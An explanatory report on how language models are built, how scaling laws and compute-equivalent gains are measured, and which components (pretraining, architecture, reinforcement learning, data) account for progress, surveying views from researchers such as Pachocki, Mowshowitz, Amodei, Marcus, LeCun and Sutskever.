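# Which components of large language models are still improving, and which show diminishing returns

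## How a language model is built and what a plateau means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such programs. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed it a very large body of text and adjust the parameters step by step to improve its predictions. In this report, a component is any part of the system or its training that engineers can change while holding the rest fixed, such as the way the program splits up text, the layout of the network, or the practice on maths problems late in training.

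Researchers disagree about which components are still improving and which show diminishing returns. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "plateau" for at least four different things.

### One sentence through the system

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers score a model. Before the model processes the sentence, a fixed piece of software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words mostly get one token each, so this sentence becomes four tokens, while a rare surname might need several. The model receives only the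 numbers, not the letters.

A lookup table then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of values learned in training. Tokens used in similar ways end up with similar embeddings. At this point, "like" has the same embedding in "I like chocolate" as in "he looks like his brother".

Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

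Attention moves information between positions in the text. For every token the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update "like", the layer takes the query of "like" and multiplies it with the keys of "I", "really" and "like" itself, which gives three scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the three values under those weights:

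output for token i = Σ w(i,j) · v(j), summed over all j up to i, where w(i,j) = softmax of q(i)·k(j)/√d

Here d is the length of the key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, "really" contributes half of what "like" takes in at this step. The sum stops at token i because the model has to predict the later words. Each token needs a score against every earlier one, so the computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length.

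The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It uses one matrix to widen the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the vector to its original width. This part contains most of a standard transformer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces it with many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so designers can add parameters without adding much computation per token.

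After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "like" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. "Chocolate" might get 1%, while "the" or "this" might get more.

Pretraining gives the model's parameters useful values. The model processes a huge body of text and code, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result, called the base model, continues text well but makes a poor assistant, because it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer.

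Post-training covers everything after that. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a maths problem or a program many times, software rather than people checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to Raschka, pretraining puts the knowledge in, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software that supplies tools and runs the model in a loop, lets the model apply it.

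When somebody uses the finished model, it produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again. The keys and values of "I", "really" and "like" each depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they do not change when "chocolate" is added. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes keys and values only for the new token. This avoids a great deal of repeated work, but the cache grows with every token, so designers keep looking for attention variants that shrink it. A model can also generate intermediate steps before it answers. This is called inference-time reasoning, and it improves answers by using more computation when the model runs.

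### Two inputs that are easy to mistake for components

Compute and data are used to train a model but are not parts of it in the sense above. Researchers measure training compute (C) in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and usually estimate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

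Both inputs are regularly counted as progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, acknowledges that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for what has been measured, because much of the gain may come from better data. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows how this miscounting happens. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an older model, BERT, for about 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounting makes this look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT in the first place.

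### Scoring the predictions

The standard score for a base model is log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "really" after "I", 0.10 to "like" after "I really", and 0.01 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 2.30 and 4.61. Their average, 3.61, is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 37, which corresponds to a choice among 37 equally likely tokens. If further training doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.02, the average drops by 0.23.

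Longer passages and more regular text give lower figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in a post that recent OpenAI base models have figures below 0.8 on the company's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% for the correct token.

The number means little unless we know the test text and the tokenizer. A tokenizer with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions over the same passage, so the average rises even if the model is no worse. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and relays a suggestion from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft to report bits per byte instead. In the chocolate example, the three predictions total 15.6 bits and cover 22 bytes of text, so the score is 0.71 bits per byte however the tokenizer splits the words.

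Loss is less suitable for comparing models trained on different data, since a model tends to do best on text like its own. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) therefore compared such models on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead, accepting noisier results. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure gains that come after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning drastically raises a model's abilities but doesn't improve its perplexity.

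### The scaling law

Loss falls with compute in a fairly regular way. The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. E is the irreducible loss. People who have written "I really like" go on in many different ways, and no predictor, however good, can know which. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) accordingly splits the loss into the entropy of the language itself and an excess that a better model could remove, and points out that nobody can compute the split from the text alone.

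So researchers infer E from the curve, and their estimates vary. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) settle on 1.9 for a commonly used collection of web text. They list earlier fits, on this and other collections, between 1.68 and 2.01. Two teams using the same measurements got 1.69 and 1.8.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an exponent close to α = 0.05, which means that loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute. At α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss, A·C^(−α), by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a reduction of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left and takes ten times as much added compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

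That exponent is on the low side, and the arithmetic is very sensitive to it:

| Exponent α | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the worked example) | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues, small transformers) | 19% | about 1,700× |
| 0.154 (DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, as Gundlach and colleagues cite it) | 30% | about 90× |

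Some of the spread reflects different text and tokenizers, and some may come from how E is treated. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted loss against model size for six open models, with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. The same paper notes that total loss should trace a curve on logarithmic axes. The curve flattens as it nears E even when the law holds perfectly, so a bend is not by itself a sign that scaling has broken down. The law is also not guaranteed to hold outside the range of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slopes can differ between regimes.

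Even with a curve this flat, loss can fall steadily from year to year if compute grows fast enough. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With α = 0.05, that growth removes 6.8% of the reducible loss every year for as long as it lasts. If developers start with one unit of compute and a reducible loss of 1, they add 3.1 units in the first year and reduce the loss by 0.068. In the fifth year, they add about 876 units and reduce it by 0.051. The yearly reductions are similar, but each unit added in the fifth year reduces the loss by about 1/375 as much as one added in the first. Whether this model family appears to have plateaued can therefore depend on whether loss is plotted against date or compute.

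### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare a new method with an old one by measuring how much compute the new one saves. Ho and colleagues give the simplest case, in which an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method at compute C/f(C) matches the old method at compute C. Improvements can then differ in how the gain changes with compute, as well as in its size.

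Some improvements are worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. On a chart of loss against compute, they shift the whole curve left, parallel to the old one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method worth 2× at 10¹⁵ operations and still worth 2× at 10²⁵. With α = 0.05, such a doubling removes 3.4% of the reducible loss at any scale, and removing another 3.4% requires finding another doubling.

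Other improvements steepen the exponent. If the old method has constants A and α, the new one A′ and a larger α′, and both face the same floor, then setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

and the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 to the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, and 0.093 to the transformer. With those values f grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. They fitted small models only, of 29 million parameters at most, and how far the line continues is a fair thing to doubt. Improvements whose gain changes with compute are scale-dependent, and they are awkward to find. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare methods at two levels of compute for this reason, because a method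 can look useless or even harmful in a cheap test and pay off handsomely in a large one.

When a component's benefit depends on scale, gains from added compute are also credited to the component. The advantage of an unchanged transformer over the LSTM will grow every year that training budgets grow.

The gain from a higher ceiling has no finite value. If a model can take in only 1,000 tokens at a time, no amount of training compute will let it use a fact that appeared 5,000 tokens earlier. If a new design can use that fact, f(C) is undefined for that level of performance, because the old design cannot reach it with any amount of compute. Much of what people hope for from memory and reinforcement learning is a higher ceiling, which a multiplier cannot express.

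### Four questions inside one word

Asking whether language models have plateaued may mean asking how much the next tenfold increase in compute will improve them. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. Returns have diminished in this way from the start, so finding that they still do is not new. It would be new to find that α had fallen or that measured losses had begun to exceed those predicted by the fitted curve.

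A plateau may instead concern returns to research effort. Epoch AI describes the usual measure as the factor, written 2^r, by which compute efficiency rises when all the research ever done on a problem doubles. If r = 1, efficiency doubles too. If r = 0.5, it rises by about 41%, and the field has to quadruple its cumulative effort to double efficiency. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1 with wide error bars, so the data don't support confident claims that ideas are running out or that they are not.

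Improvement can also mean change over calendar time, which is what most charts in the press show. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds faster growth in an index that pools many benchmarks, and the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Because the index measures finished systems, it can't show which component caused the gains, and it could have risen even if pretraining had not improved.

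Finally, a plateau can mean closeness to a hard limit, such as the irreducible loss, a perfect test score, or the amount of text in existence. The most important of these limits, the irreducible loss, is unknown. If a model's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7, that step removes half of the reducible loss when the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth when the floor is 0.3. OpenAI does not know the entropy of its own test data, which sets this floor. It expects measured progress to slow near the floor. It also conjectures that smaller reductions in loss there will bring larger gains in ability.

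These tests give different results for the transformer's network design. When Gundlach and colleagues undid several of the main refinements made since 2017, the exponent barely moved, from 0.093 to 0.089, so the design looks close to flat if judged by how much those years of research changed the slope. But its lead over the LSTM still grows with compute, so it seems to improve year after year. Their fits put the floor near 1.9 for old and new designs alike, so there is no sign that the transformer has a stricter hard limit of its own.

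Those verdicts cover only improvements in loss per operation. FlashAttention, a way of organising the attention calculation on the chip, cuts the time and energy of training but not the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is zero. Patel and Han suspect that most of the value of work on model design lies in benefits this measure misses, such as keeping very large training runs stable and affordable enough to carry out.

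## Five views of what progress rests on

People who agree that language models have improved quickly still disagree about what caused the improvement, and therefore about how long it can continue. Five explanations have serious defenders. They conflict less than the debate suggests, because some defenders measure the cost of pretraining, some judge the finished product, and some consider abilities that no language model has yet.

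### Compute and a few inventions

The simplest explanation is that developers found one very good architecture and have put more compute through it ever since. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains they can reconstruct up to 2023 to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Both changes help more at larger scale, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as developers use more compute, even if the transformer itself doesn't change.

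Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach a similar conclusion from a statistical analysis of 809 released models. They estimate how much benchmark scores depend on training compute, release date and developer, and attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Clever techniques matter much more below the frontier, where they let developers build small, cheap models that match older large ones. The study leaves out reasoning models and ends in March 2025, so it doesn't cover the period when reinforcement learning became a large part of training. It also shares an author, Neil Thompson of MIT, with the study by Gundlach and colleagues, so the two are not entirely independent.

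Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that refinements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten. He suspects that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best achievable efficiency, unless somebody changes the problem. Tuning software to a particular chip can save a lot, but the savings are limited because software cannot use more than 100% of the chip or store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes also counts better data as a source of training efficiency and thinks the methods behind longer context windows were probably very important, but he cannot quantify either. He considers reinforcement learning a real advance that cannot sensibly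 be expressed as a saving in compute.

If this explanation is right, progress is vulnerable to anything that slows the growth of compute. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth slows, and they doubt that any company or country could keep a lead without superior access to compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that research would suffer too, because researchers with limited compute might never notice ideas that help only in large training runs. Several years of fast frontier progress on flat training budgets would be strong evidence against all three.

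### One component takes over from another

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that progress came from different parts of the system at different times. OpenAI's published loss figures show little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, yet the finished products differed a great deal. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so on his reading the shift away from it was temporary.

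Patel and Han's experiments concern pretraining, but in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* they write that whether pretraining progress is speeding up or slowing down is not the most important question for AI progress overall, because so many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also thinks that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over from pretraining as the main source of progress, but he puts more weight on how much compute they need for each further gain. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he concedes that the test set is small. One possible source of error is the tokenizer, since OpenAI moved to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without a correction for that change, the later models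 would look worse than they were, and the chart would hide some real improvement in pretraining during the years that look flat. This matters because the flat stretch is the best evidence that the main source of progress changed at all.

If the main source of progress did move from one component to another, a plateau in one component tells us little about overall progress, as long as developers can find another with easy gains left. Somebody who watched only pretraining loss in 2024 and 2025 would have predicted stagnation and missed the reasoning models. But past shifts don't guarantee another, and overall progress would slow if reinforcement learning became expensive before another source of gains was ready.

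### Pretraining creates, later stages draw out

Jakub Pachocki puts pretraining at the centre of the same history. In his account for OpenAI, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a compressor on a huge dataset, and then elicits the abilities hidden in the result through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A compressor here is a predictor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki admits that newer methods blur the boundary between the stages, but he still thinks that pretraining creates capability and the other stages direct it.

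His best argument is that reinforcement learning for reasoning models started from an ability that pretraining had produced. He says GPT-4 could already make productive use of written-out intermediate steps, which motivated OpenAI to train models to do so. His other example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it switched to a base model with a lower loss. Sebastian Raschka divides the work in much the same way and also holds that pretraining has not plateaued. OpenAI as a whole has adopted Pachocki's measure, perplexity, which the company's *People must remain in control of the future* calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

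Mowshowitz replies that correlation is weak evidence of causation when everything improves over time, so the better base model need not have caused the jump in mathematics. He also asks how much of the gain in capability shows up in perplexity at all. The progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is another difficulty for Pachocki's view. He could answer that GPT-4 already had the later abilities in latent form, but then almost any gain from post-training would count as drawing out a latent ability, and it would be hard to say what evidence could prove him wrong.

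His claim is easier to test if it means that the base model sets a limit. Developers could give two base models with different losses the same post-training and see whether more reinforcement learning closes the gap. A rougher comparison is already possible, because Microsoft reports that its MAI-2 base model scores about as well as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer. If the finished products still differ widely in ability, the difference must come from later training, the harness or some quality of the base model that perplexity doesn't measure.

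Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as log-perplexity on OpenAI's code falls to around 0.7, though he does not know which ones. He thinks AI systems could start making fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part to automation. If he is right, a plateau in reinforcement learning would be a minor problem, since a better base model would give developers more capability to draw out, but a lasting plateau in pretraining would eventually stop everything else from improving.

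### Many modest gains

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes progress as a steady supply of "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company reach the same result with less compute. In a 2025 passage quoted by Byrnes, he says that every frontier company regularly finds them, many of about 1.2×, some of about 2×, and occasionally one of about 10×. He guesses that together they now amount to roughly 4× a year. Eight improvements of 1.2× would be enough if their effects multiply, since 1.2⁸ is about 4.3. An outsider who examined components one at a time might see only minor gains, conclude that each component had plateaued, and miss the total.

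These gains may not multiply, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain from the refinements they tested was considerably smaller than the product of the separate gains. Byrnes suspects that Amodei also counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, engineers may have to work hard just to keep the larger cluster as busy as the old one. If the company records that work as an algorithmic gain and the extra chips as more compute, it counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training than he does.

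Skarupke's *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (January 2026) attributes progress to many changes, none of which would be badly missed alone, and gives no multiplier for their combined effect. Skarupke observes that the code of a modern open model still looks like the transformer of 2017, but almost every detail has changed. For example, developers now store numbers in as few as four bits, and they let attention put its weight somewhere harmless when no earlier token is relevant. In two years, hobbyists who race to train a small model to a fixed quality have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and he credits better optimizers with about half of that improvement.

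Some of the listed improvements become valuable only together. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, needed long context windows, reinforcement learning and the ability to use outside tools before users could leave it to do a job unattended. This is a better argument than the list because it explains how small steps can suddenly change what a product can do. Skarupke used to think that language models needed an algorithmic breakthrough to stop making odd mistakes. He now expects that small steps can solve the problem, though he would be surprised if there were no large ones.

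The AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng also calls progress piecemeal. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To improve a model in a niche of healthcare or in one programming language, researchers now find or generate data for that field and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. A compute multiplier reduces the compute needed for everything a model learns, whereas researchers have to repeat the work Ng describes for each field. He expects rapid progress to continue this way, with some help from generalisation, but he also expects many more years of hard work and rejects the idea that general human-level AI is only a few years off.

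### Three claims that something is missing

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever make separate claims about scaling, though commentators often group them together as critics of it. Evidence against one claim often doesn't count against the others.

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), the cognitive scientist Marcus argued that progress was slowing. He plotted scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one over the following 13 months to GPT-4 Turbo. A score near 100% has little room to rise, so he also checked a *New York Times* word puzzle on which models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern. Several companies had meanwhile caught up with GPT-4, but none had clearly passed it.

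Marcus called the evidence tentative, and his claim failed as a forecast for the whole field. Reasoning models arrived later that year, and Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has since risen faster than before. He may still have been right about pretraining at OpenAI, if the flat stretch in its loss figures is real. Faster progress on benchmarks also doesn't settle his complaint that models still made things up and committed stupid errors, or his suggestion that reliable AI might require starting over.

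LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks progress depends on the subject matter. At a meeting in Seoul, he said that understanding language had turned out to be easy, unlike understanding the real world (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, October 2026). He said no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He thinks next-token prediction does well in code and mathematics because sequences there are predictable, while most information about the physical world is not.

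His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, explains the design he favours, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. It compresses what it observes into an abstract state and predicts that state, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel. A robot running one version learned to move objects it had never seen before. Language models could keep improving at mathematics for years without weakening LeCun's argument, but a robot that ran on a scaled-up language model and learned new physical tasks as quickly as a child would be strong evidence against it.

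Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wants a new principle of learning and doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He divides recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). One of his reasons is that pretraining data is finite, as TMTPost's *Ilya Sutskever Says AI's 'Scaling Era' is Ending* reports. The more fundamental one, in remarks CTech quotes, is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

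Sutskever still sees a use for large computers. In July 2026 his company agreed a deal with Nvidia that would raise its compute about tenfold, and he said it had research "worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The company has released no notable model or paper, so outsiders cannot check whether it has found what he thinks is missing. Ng agrees with him that people generalise far better than models do, and from far less experience, but concludes that developers can make up for this weakness in models with data and labour.

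### Which of these fit together

The emphasis on compute is compatible with Sutskever's call for new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues themselves suggest that future efficiency gains may depend on fundamentally new architectures rather than refinements, and Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. The emphasis on compute also fits Pachocki's account, since more compute helps lower pretraining loss. LeCun could accept nearly everything Pachocki says about code and mathematics and still deny that progress there leads to competent robots.

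Mowshowitz and Pachocki both believe that pretraining improved in 2026, but they disagree about the years before and about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only exposes them. Skarupke's long list can accommodate the rise of reasoning models, which he counts among the big visible changes. Byrnes and Amodei disagree most sharply. Byrnes thinks refinements to the transformer and its training have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total since 2018, while Amodei thinks the reduction is fourfold every year. Both can be right only if Amodei is also counting data, longer context or hardware-specific engineering.

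Seven questions separate the views:

- What produced past gains? Gundlach and colleagues point to compute and a few inventions, Amodei to a continuous supply of improvements. Patel and Han found in small experiments that better data had contributed more than better model design. Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates mostly failed to account for either data quality or inventions whose value grows with scale.
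- Is pretraining still improving? Pachocki says it is, and steeply. Sutskever expects the data to run out. Much depends on synthetic data, text that models generate for training, because Patel and Han warn that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if its benefits are limited.
- Do architecture and tokenization have room left? Skarupke sees dozens of directions still to explore within the transformer. Byrnes thinks that the tokenizers in common use barely differ in quality.
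- How far does reinforcement learning scale? If each training environment teaches only a narrow set of tasks, as Ng describes, the bill grows with the number of tasks. If Pachocki is right, the base model sets the limit.
- Can developers and users afford the gains from inference? Reasoning models cost more to run, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Byrnes credits distillation with most of the fall in the price of a given quality, and distillation needs a stronger model to copy.
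- Is memory a bottleneck? A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and Ng suggests that people may generalise better partly because they learn continuously from feedback. Skarupke counts longer context windows, and summaries of what no longer fits in them, as real progress, but neither changes the parameters.
- Is total progress slowing? Marcus thought so in 2024, while Mowshowitz sees acceleration in 2026. Mertens and colleagues make the answer conditional on whether compute keeps growing at its historical rate.

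## How much past progress each component explains

By the best-known estimate, a developer in 2023 would have needed about 1/22,000 of the compute to match a language model pretrained with 2012 methods. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months.

Most of their evidence was other people's results. They gathered scores for 231 models on standard test texts, along with each model's size, training data and publication date. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more the later a model appeared:

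L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β, where N_eff = N·e^(a(Y−Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y−Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress. If a 2020 model predicts better than its size and data would have allowed in 2015, the fit attributes the difference to the passage of time. The 22,000 therefore measures the improvement left over after accounting for size and data, without identifying its source.

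The estimate is also imprecise. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, accepts that an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill may be "quite a devastating rebuttal". The fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the two effects, and methods might have improved up to nine times more slowly than Ho estimated. Even on the original figures, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

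### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring how much each component contributed. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. Then they replaced one modern feature at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
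|---|---|
| Rescaling each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87× |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the nonlinear function | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

None of these changes halves the compute, and their benefits overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four refinements at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, although multiplying the separate gains predicted a loss of 3.55×. They compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because individual training runs give a loss of 2.7× and the fitted curves give 1.33×.

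They also compared the full modern transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted an advantage of 21.7×, but the measured advantage was 7.9×. Most of that came from the switch of architecture, since the four later refinements contribute little. Including the literature's figures for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76×, which is still smaller than 22,000× by a factor of 290.

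### Two changes that grew with compute

The missing factor could come from changes whose value increases with scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The transformer's 7.9× advantage over the LSTM applies at a loss of 5.3, equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 4.4, or about 81 tokens, the advantage was 29×. Extending the fitted lines to 2017 levels of compute gives 77×. The transformer without its later refinements had nearly the same scaling exponent as the modern one, so the gain from those refinements did not show the same growth.

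The other change is in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. Since C = 6ND, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

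By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, the error in Kaplan's rule matters much more for large training runs than for small ones. With 10²³ operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.12 for the first and 2.00 for the second, and a well-balanced run could reach 2.12 with about a seventh of the compute. At 10¹⁹ operations, the two rules give almost the same loss. Byrnes suggests that the mistake survived until 2022 because it made little difference before training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

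At the compute of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the following gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including an assumed 2× for mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
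| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. If two changes each give a tenfold gain, each accounts for half of the combined hundredfold gain. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes explain 88% of the reconstructed progress. The remaining 6.5× gap to Ho's estimate could reflect data, tokenizers, many small untested changes, or errors in the extrapolation.

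Those errors could be large. The first version of the paper estimated 6,930×. The revision halved that estimate, though the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives the original figure. According to Epoch AI, the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the line to 2023 extends to more than 100,000 times the compute used in those experiments. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller, the total falls to 485×, and if it is 25% larger, the total rises to 35,860×, assuming the altered lines still pass through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. Without that constraint, the range is from 17× to more than two million.

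The comparison may also favour the transformer, because researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent unsuitable for transformers, until better settings removed most of its disadvantage. On the other hand, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments could miss gains that matter for long texts.

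The ranking is more credible than the multipliers. The same two changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried. The scale-dependent share could be too low. Forethought cites two studies of the gain from mixture of experts. The estimated gain is 7× at 10²² operations in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other, and it keeps growing with compute in both.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

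When an improvement grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is used as the reference. Suppose a laboratory adopts the transformer in 2018, when it has a 20× advantage over the LSTM, and never changes it. The laboratory quadruples its training compute every year, and the transformer's advantage grows by 60% a year. The 20× is invented, but the growth rate is close to the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate.

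| Year | Training compute | Advantage over the LSTM | Advantage over the 2018 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 20× | 1× |
| 2019 | 4 | 32× | 1× |
| 2020 | 16 | 51× | 1× |
| 2021 | 64 | 82× | 1× |
| 2022 | 256 | 131× | 1× |
| 2023 | 1,024 | 210× | 1× |

Training methods appear to have improved tenfold in five years if the reference is the LSTM, but not at all if it is the 2018 transformer. The second result correctly reflects that nobody at the laboratory invented anything. The tenfold gain is real in a limited sense, because a laboratory still using LSTMs would fall further behind each year. But no research after 2018 produced it, and it would stop growing if compute did.

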